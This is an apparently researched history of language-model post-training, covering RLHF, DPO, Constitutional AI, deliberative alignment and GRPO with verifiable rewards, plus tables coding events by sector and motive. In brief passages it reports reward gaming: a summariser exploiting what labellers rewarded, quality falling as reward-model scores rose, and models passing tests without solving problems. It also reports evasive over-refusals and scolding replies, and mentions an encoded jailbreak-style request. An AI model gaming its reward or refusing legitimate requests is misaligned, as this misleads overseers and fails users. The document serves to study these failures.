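By 2017, researchers had used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari agents. Over the next five years, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind got the same idea to work on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training may answer a question with more questions, because text on the internet often continues that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, which follows instructions much more reliably. This trace ends with that procedure.

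The term RLHF is about as recent as the procedure. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace it to papers from 2021 and 2022. Christiano and colleagues had used an older name, preference-based reinforcement learning.

### The three stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model is trained further to imitate them. InstructGPT's researchers used about 13,000 prompts.

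The second stage produces the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model starts as a language model and is modified to output a single score instead of text. It then learns from the comparisons with essentially the same loss as in 2017.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the language model responds to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores each response. Nobody labels anything at this point. Training adjusts the language model to maximise

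$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt (or, in the last term, a piece of ordinary text), y is a response, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score. The model being trained gives y with probability π(y|x), and the supervised model from the first stage gives it with probability π_start(y|x). The researchers choose the constants β and γ.

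The first term rewards responses that people would probably prefer, and the second penalizes drifting away from the starting model. The logarithm, averaged over the model's responses, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If β is 0.1 and a response that scores 3 has become a thousand times likelier than it was at the start, the penalty is 0.69 and the net reward is 2.31. For a strange string with the same score that has become a billion times likelier, the penalty is 2.07 and the net reward is 0.93.

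In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave two general reasons for the penalty. It keeps the responses varied, and it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. They also showed that training on the first two terms would ideally multiply the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), with the results rescaled to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

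Ouyang and colleagues added the last term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. The term continues training the model on its original training text. This recovered most of the lost performance, which increasing β did not do.

### Where the parts came from

The third stage needs an algorithm for changing the model. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected and less likely if it earned less, but one step that is too large can ruin a working model. Schulman, Levine and colleagues at Berkeley introduced TRPO, which limits the size of each step, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). TRPO was later used to train the robots in the 2017 preference experiments. John Schulman moved to OpenAI, where he, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy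 Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO keeps some of TRPO's benefits and is much simpler to program. The language researchers could use it ready-made, since it had already become OpenAI's default algorithm, according to a company statement quoted in the 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

TRPO limits each step relative to the one before, so a model can still move far from where it started over thousands of steps. The KL penalty in RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed starting point. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used such a penalty in *Sequence Tutor*, on networks that wrote melodies. They first trained a network to predict the next note in real music, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory. The penalty kept the network close to what it had learned from real music. The team came from Google Brain and several universities,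 and took the underlying mathematics from control theory.

In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They based the reward on how people reacted, such as whether their replies sounded happy and how long they kept talking. They argued that asking people to mark good responses by hand does not scale. Ziegler and colleagues cited both papers for the penalty, but paid people to mark responses.

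The first stage resembles instruction tuning, which trains a model on many existing tasks rewritten as instructions. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and two universities, presented what its researchers believed was the first evidence that instructions help a model with tasks it wasn't trained on. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google trained a model called FLAN on more than 60 datasets. When given no worked examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests.

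This looks like parallel discovery. Ouyang and colleagues discussed both papers as related work but credited their own method to earlier OpenAI research. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data, and their labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the FLAN-tuned model 78 percent of the time. They attributed this to academic datasets favouring tasks with answers a program can mark. Such tasks made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

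### The experiments

Ziegler and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Workers from the labelling company Scale AI read the opening of a book passage and picked the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its "positive and happy" continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time.

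The model did less well at summarising, and after 60,000 choices by labellers it mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post slightly better than the model's summaries. They had been told to penalise errors but not copying, and they could find an accurate summary quickly by checking for copied sentences. The model learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers only 46 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 25 percent.

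Böhm and colleagues took the same step in the same month as OpenAI with *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), which had funding from the German Research Foundation. They learned a reward function from people's ratings of about 2,500 news summaries, then used it to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues described the work as concurrent with their own, and OpenAI's next paper cited both as the work it followed.

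In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) mostly changed how they worked with labellers. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77 percent of pairs, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The team also started from a model already fine-tuned on human summaries, so all three stages were now in place.

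Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the human-written originals 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also did not test what would have happened if people had spent the same labelling effort writing better examples, so the experiment cannot show that comparisons were the best use of the money.

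They also tested what happens when training optimises too strongly for the reward model's score. Summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements. This is the main evidence that the KL penalty is needed.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions with references. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69 percent of the time. Labellers preferred it to a model that only imitated demonstrations 68 percent of the time,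 compared with 58 percent for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having a reward model, at least when there was enough compute to generate 64 answers per question.

InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to whatever customers asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers after a screening test, and most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger model was plain GPT-3, with no supervised fine-tuning. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, writes in his essay *What just happened?* that it had already been fine-tuned this way, which makes the result seem more striking than it was.

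Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with good examples in its prompt 71 percent of the time. They preferred it to the version that had gone through only the first stage of training about 73 percent of the time, and this comparison is the fairest measure of what the later stages added. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT's output contained invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. However, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. It also usually complied with harmful requests, because OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training.

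Anthropic studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed using a general assistant to test alignment techniques, with the goal of making it helpful, honest and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on two sets of comparisons. For one set, workers asked the model for help and picked the better response. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. A reward model trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on both could learn both. Workers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57 percent of the time, but Bai and colleagues warned against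 applying this result to real-world tasks.

Anthropic's researchers retrained their models roughly every week on fresh conversations. They did not first train them to imitate human-written answers, and argued that only the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning were essential. Anthropic's next method, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started with helpful-only models trained in the same way.

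*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow, an assistant that DeepMind built on a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers split good behaviour into 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, then judged whether it had. A second reward model learned to predict these violations, and training combined its scores with ordinary preferences. Raters got Sparrow to break the rule in 8 percent of these conversations. When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78 percent of the time. But the training could worsen some social biases.

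Sparrow learned with the same type of algorithm as the 2017 Atari agents, not PPO. Different projects did without PPO, the first stage, or even reinforcement learning, but all of them used a reward model trained on human judgements.

### How people carried the method between companies

The three companies published much of this work, and researchers moved between them. Geoffrey Irving was the last author of the 2019 OpenAI paper and of DeepMind's 2022 Sparrow paper. Between the two papers, according to Ngo, who was at DeepMind from 2018, Irving persuaded the company to take large language models seriously and helped start its first, Gopher, in 2020. Ngo quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalling that he had expected Sparrow's training to fail because it "seemed too easy".

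Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both OpenAI summarisation papers, left to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Eight of the 31 people who wrote the helpful and harmless assistant paper had also co-written OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. One of them, Tom Brown, had also worked on the 2017 preference experiments. Amanda Askell contributed to InstructGPT at OpenAI but had moved to Anthropic by the time it came out.

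Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in 2021 and co-led the InstructGPT team. Paul Christiano led the 2020 summarisation team and then left to work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Schulman, who brought policy-gradient methods from Berkeley, worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT. Ngo believes that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

With this much movement, three similar assistants within a year are poor evidence of independent discovery. The work of Böhm and colleagues, who had no such connection to OpenAI, is a better test of how easily others would have found the method.

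### Why companies did nearly all of it

Computing costs explain less than one might expect. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their larger model with reinforcement learning, which would cost $15,000 to $23,000 at an assumed price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. The full project cost much more because it also took thousands of hours of labelling and many trial runs, but a large research grant might have covered it. For InstructGPT, the final supervised and reinforcement learning runs together took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

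Only those who already had the model could do the tuning cheaply. OpenAI let outsiders send prompts to GPT-3, and the instruction-tuning researchers at the Allen Institute thanked the company for this access. But reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, which OpenAI did not release. University researchers could have used the public GPT-2, but the results might have discouraged them, because Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests while raising those of large models. Size was not the whole obstacle, though, since labellers liked the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, which had only 1.3 billion parameters.

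OpenAI also had customers, who gave it thousands of real requests to train on, while academic researchers mostly had datasets built for automatic marking. The companies could also keep a labelling team going for months and correct its work as problems appeared, which seems to explain much of the difference between the 2019 and 2020 summaries.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues ran labelling, reward training and reinforcement learning at the same time, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Little of this engineering was the kind of work that counts towards a doctorate. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, pointed out that companies had rarely released their reward models, so outsiders had little to build on. OpenAI and Anthropic did release some of their comparison data.

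### Coding the events

The motives are harder to code than the sectors. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term worries about misaligned AI partly motivated their work, and the InstructGPT paper came from OpenAI's alignment team. Ngo objects that someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same work. He is probably right about the projects' effects, but the motive code records the researchers' aims. WebGPT is the most borderline case. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that models able to look things up would be more honest, but the table lists it as capability because Nakano and colleagues presented it mainly as a way to answer questions better.

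This count leaves out the 2017 preference paper, which already appears in the previous case, and the two instruction-tuning papers, because OpenAI does not seem to have built on them. Including the instruction-tuning papers would add one lab event and one event shared between universities and a non-profit. *Sequence Tutor* has three authors who listed both Google Brain and a university, and each of them counts as half lab and half university. Labs account for about 8.4 of the 12 events, including every event after 2019, and universities account for about 3.6.

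| Year | Event | Sector | Motive | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Schulman and colleagues: TRPO | Academic | Capability | Cited |
| 2016 | Jaques and colleagues: KL penalty for melodies and molecules | Mixed (3.5 academic authors, 2.5 lab) | Capability | Cited |
| 2017 | Schulman and colleagues: PPO | Lab | Capability | Cited |
| 2019 | Jaques and colleagues: KL penalty for chatbots | Academic | Capability | Cited |
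| 2019 | Böhm and colleagues: learned reward for news summaries | Academic | Capability | Cited |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues: human preferences with GPT-2 | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues: summaries in three stages | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2021 | Nakano and colleagues: WebGPT | Lab | Capability | Cited |
| 2021 | *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
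| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues: InstructGPT | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues: helpful and harmless assistant | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2022 | Glaese and colleagues: Sparrow | Lab | Alignment | Attested by participants |

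## Direct preference optimization, AI feedback and checkable rewards

RLHF worked, but it needed tens of thousands of human comparisons, a separate reward model and an often unstable reinforcement learning algorithm. Three later changes each removed part of this work. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Stanford University, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. AI feedback, which Anthropic introduced for judgements about harm, replaces many of the human judges. Checkable rewards, which the Chinese company DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI made popular, come from a program that marks answers right or wrong.

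### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, which is the reward minus a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a single prompt x, some algebra turns that objective into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

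where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the starting model and the reward. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical. The best possible model is therefore π\*, the rescaled version of the starting model that Ziegler and colleagues described in 2019.

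Nobody can compute π\* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 responses that are 100 pieces long. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), and it cancels. If y⁺ is the response that the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison becomes

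$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the reward model's loss from 2017, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward. A developer can minimise it on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new text during training.

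When training begins, the model still matches its starting point, so it gives the person's choice a 50 percent chance and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The predicted chance rises only to 53 percent and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach 73 percent, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow about 22,000-fold, so a small β lets the model move far from its starting point.

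Each comparison also changes the model more when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. The update is scaled in proportion to the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response being the better one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one could make the model's text degenerate.

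They also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model. Every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry formula differs only by such an amount from one that can be written as β ln(π/π_start). In practice the two methods can still produce different models, since PPO trains on new responses from the model and DPO trains only on existing comparisons.

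### What DPO took from control theory

Rafailov and colleagues credited the formula for the best model to four earlier papers, the oldest of which is a 2007 paper on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal. Peters and Schaal's method, reward-weighted regression, has a robot imitate its own past actions and give more weight to those that earned more reward. Researchers at Berkeley extended it to large neural networks in 2019, and two more papers had applied the formula to language models by 2023.

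The contributions statement at the end of the DPO paper confirms the connection. Archit Sharma started a discussion about using weighted regression instead of PPO. Rafael Rafailov, in conversations with Eric Mitchell, proposed treating the language model as a reward model, and he then derived the loss. Mitchell wrote the first working version. The new step was to solve the old formula for the reward and notice that the intractable sum cancels.

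### The DPO experiments

The first test was to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the comparisons, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned the most reward at any given distance from the starting model. It beat PPO even when PPO could use the true reward.

The second test was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. With 272 responses, the true figure could plausibly lie between 52 and 64 percent. GPT-4's judgments matched people's about as often as people's matched each other's. Under simple instructions, however, GPT-4 chose longer and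 more repetitive summaries than people did. For the main results, Rafailov and colleagues therefore also told it to look for concise ones, which generally brought its win rates closer to the human ones.

On conversations, DPO did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers did not properly compare it with PPO here, because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model. So the results support the claim that DPO provides most of the benefits of RLHF with less computation, at least for small models. They are weaker evidence that DPO would beat PPO at a company that had spent years tuning PPO.

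All six DPO researchers worked at Stanford. Their funders included the Office of Naval Research, which had also paid for the clip comparisons of Wilson and colleagues in 2012. The human comparisons of summaries came from OpenAI, and the 170,000 conversations came from Anthropic. GPT-J and Pythia, the model used for conversations, came from EleutherAI, a group that began as volunteers on a chat server. Stanford could hardly have tested DPO this way without data from two companies and models from independent researchers, and these contributions are left out when DPO is counted as a Stanford event.

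Developers took up DPO quickly. The French company Mistral used it for the assistant version of its Mixtral model in December 2023. Meta used it for Llama 3.1 in 2024, after finding that it needed less computing power than PPO for large models. The Allen Institute used it for Tülu 3. All three organizations released the parameters of these models. OpenAI added DPO to its fine-tuning service for customers in December 2024, though this doesn't show that OpenAI trains its own models that way.

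### Constitutional AI

DPO still needs somebody to make the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning but stopped asking people which responses were harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 principles and had a language model apply them.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggests an app for it. The researchers then ask the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking the wifi. The researchers repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. People had written about 42,000 of the prompts, and a model had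 written the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage follows RLHF closely. The model from the first stage writes two responses to a provocative prompt. Another model reads both, along with a principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is less harmful. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label. If it gives 80 percent to the first response, the reward model learns to predict 80 percent rather than 100. The researchers trained the reward model on these labels and about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, then finished with reinforcement learning.

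People still wrote the principles, many of the prompts and every helpfulness label. The AI replaced them only in labeling harmlessness, which had required reading a great deal of unpleasant text.

Crowd workers made over 18,000 comparisons and judged the new models less harmful than similarly helpful models trained with human labels for harm. However, the test was somewhat unfair to the older method. Anthropic's earlier workers had tended to reward evasive replies, so models trained on their choices learned to write things like "I can't answer that". For the new test, Anthropic told workers to prefer replies that explained the objection. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to human labellers.

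Other results suggest that some details of the method had little effect on harmlessness. The critiques were often inaccurate, and for large models, skipping them and going straight to the rewrite made no noticeable difference. Using more principles did not improve harmlessness scores either, though Anthropic thought it made the answers more varied. Too much training produced models that scolded users or assured them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

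### What AI feedback owes to earlier ideas about oversight

Alignment researchers had been discussing AI-assisted oversight for years before Constitutional AI. They worry that people will be unable to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves without AI help. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, at OpenAI, proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer them, and the model learns to give the combined answer on its own. OpenAI also proposed debate that year.

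*Constitutional AI* cites both proposals and gives "scaling supervision" as its first motive. Amodei co-wrote all three papers, and the acknowledgements of *Constitutional AI* thank Christiano for discussions. The link is therefore unusually well documented, but what the method shares with the proposals is mainly their purpose. It does not split up questions or stage arguments. Its judge is a language model of ordinary ability applying a written rule, and Anthropic's researchers could have checked its decisions themselves if they had spent the time.

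Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* describes three earlier papers as very similar to its first stage. A 2021 paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Allen Institute tested whether models change their answers when given ethical advice in plain language. At New York University, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had people comment on a model's answers, had the model revise the answers, and trained it on the revisions. At OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques that helped people find flaws in summaries. Ethan Perez, who worked on the New York paper, was at Anthropic by the time of *Constitutional AI*. Dividing good behaviour into written rules also resembles DeepMind's approach in Sparrow, and Maja Trebacz, who worked on Sparrow, commented on Anthropic's draft.

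### Deliberative alignment

Two years later OpenAI applied written rules to reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The method in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in front of each prompt and have the model answer, so that its reasoning refers to the policy. A reward model that can also read the policy filters out poor examples.
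3. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the rest, including the reasoning. The model learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for the scores.

People write the policy but don't write or label any answers. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, checks it against the policy on illicit behaviour, and refuses.

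OpenAI presented this as the first method to teach a model the text of its safety rules, and wrote that Constitutional AI uses such rules only to produce training labels. That is a fair description of Constitutional AI's second stage, but in the first stage the model also reasons about a written principle before it rewrites its answer. Anthropic then trained only on the rewritten answer, while OpenAI trained on both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI's method also generates text with instructions and then trains without them, which Anthropic had already done in 2021 to build its general assistant, under the name "context distillation".

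OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 could reason at length before answering, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from teaching o1 the policy.

### GRPO and checkable rewards

The third change began with mathematics. PPO normally gets its expectation of how well a response will score from a second network called a critic, which is often about as large as the language model. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group becomes the expectation. If response i gets reward R_i, its advantage is

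$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where G is the number of responses in the group and std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with PPO's limit on the size of each step and a KL penalty as before.

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are right, each gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

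According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO needs two copies of the model in memory where PPO needs three, but it usually needs many more responses per prompt. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives another reason for dropping the critic. The reward usually arrives only at the end of a response, so it is difficult to train a network to predict the reward along the way.

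GRPO works with any source of scores, and the review describes it with a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the right-or-wrong version, which replaces that model with a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. The Allen Institute gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in *Tulu 3* (2024), where it was the last training stage, after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The institute applied it to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

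Rewarding right answers was an older idea. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google had a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek made the idea famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length mostly through GRPO and rule-based rewards. DeepSeek-R1 came out only two months after Tülu 3, so the two groups probably developed large-scale training with checkable rewards independently.

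### Are checkable rewards an alignment technique?

Checkable rewards are arguably not an alignment technique. A program can check a proof or run code, but it can't check whether a reply to a grieving person was kind, or whether a question about chemistry deserved an answer. Training on right answers makes a model more capable but doesn't teach it what people want in such cases.

DeepSeek evidently saw the gap, since *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 went through a second round of reinforcement learning with a separate safety reward model, based on 106,000 prompts with safe and unsafe labels. Reasoning training can undo earlier safety training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), the harmfulness score of one 32-billion-parameter model rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after it learned to reason. Restoring safety with simple refusals then lowered the accuracy of two reasoning models by about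 15 points. The model whose harmfulness score rose had learned by imitating written reasoning, not through checkable rewards, so the result shows a risk of reasoning training in general.

On the other hand, a model that provides working code when someone asks for it is behaving as intended. Checking the code by running it also doesn't rely on appearances, which misled the people who judged the grasping robot in 2017. A model may still find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Deliberative alignment also depends on a model that can already reason, and checkable rewards are good at producing such models.

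Both positions seem partly right, and the choice between them depends on how broadly one reads "behaving as intended". The events below include checkable rewards because these rewards replace a part of RLHF. Their inventors mostly wanted more capable models, as the motive column shows.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Companies now disclose much less about post-training than OpenAI did in 2022. The clearest statement from 2026 is in the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic listed both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its techniques. Claude Opus 5 followed in the summer (its *Public Summary of Training Content* is dated July 23, 2026). In the post-training paragraph of that model's system card, Anthropic gave the aim, behaviour that fits the values in "Claude's constitution", but no method. According to the same card, crowd workers still help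 improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection". The constitution began as 16 principles, chosen in what the researchers called an ad hoc way, and is now the stated target of training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is vaguer. The only method in its short training section is reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to reason. OpenAI adds that reasoning helps its models follow its guidelines and policies, which sounds like deliberative alignment, but the section doesn't use that name. In the overview, OpenAI attributes some of the model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain there whether people, programs or other models do the grading.

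According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used specialised models to produce examples for safety and other purposes. Vendors and experienced professionals also created data. The summary doesn't mention training methods, but it is a form about data that European law requires, so the omission is weak evidence about which methods OpenAI used.

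For Google, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from late 2025, lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data.

According to these accounts, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still used human preferences in training, and Anthropic also used AI feedback. None of the passages on training names DPO, GRPO, verifiable rewards, PPO or the KL penalty. The companies may still use them, but their omission makes any attempt to trace current practice less certain.

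### Coding the events

The Allen Institute is hard to classify because it is a non-profit, which suggests independent work, but it also trains and releases its own models, as OpenAI did when it was a non-profit in 2017. The table counts *Tulu 3* as independent because the institute has remained a non-profit. Some of the paper's authors also worked at the University of Washington, so this slightly understates the universities' contribution. Student interns helped write *DeepSeekMath*, and the table counts them as lab researchers because they did the work at DeepSeek.

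DPO's motive could be classed as either alignment or capability. The table lists the motive as alignment because Rafailov and colleagues wanted control over what models do and wrote of systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". Of the four papers behind DPO's formula, the table includes only the oldest, since the others extended it. The table leaves out debate and Sparrow, which belong to other cases. Each link is to the later work in the same line or, for the endpoints, to the models that used them.

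Labs account for about 6.1 of the 12 events, universities for 4.3 and independent researchers for 1.6. Counting *Tulu 3* as lab work would raise the labs' total to 7.1. Without the four events on checkable rewards, labs would have 4 of the remaining 8, universities 3.4 and independent researchers 0.6.

| Year | Event | Sector | Motive | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Peters and Schaal: reward-weighted regression | Academic | Capability | Attested by participants |
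| 2018 | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei: amplification | Lab | Alignment | Shared people |
| 2021 | Zhao and colleagues: ethical advice in plain language | Mixed (2 academic authors, 3 independent) | Alignment | Cited |
| 2022 | Zelikman and colleagues: training on reasoning that reaches the right answer | Mixed (3.5 academic authors, 0.5 lab) | Capability | Cited |
| 2022 | Scheurer and colleagues: revising answers after written comments | Academic | Alignment | Shared people |
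| 2022 | Saunders and colleagues: models that write critiques | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2022 | *Constitutional AI* | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2023 | Rafailov and colleagues: DPO | Academic | Alignment | Cited |
| 2024 | *DeepSeekMath*: GRPO | Lab | Capability | Cited |
| 2024 | *Tulu 3*: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Independent | Capability | Resemblance only |
| 2024 | OpenAI: deliberative alignment | Lab | Alignment | Attested by participants |
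| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1: reasoning from rule-based rewards | Lab | Capability | Cited |

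## Debate between AI systems

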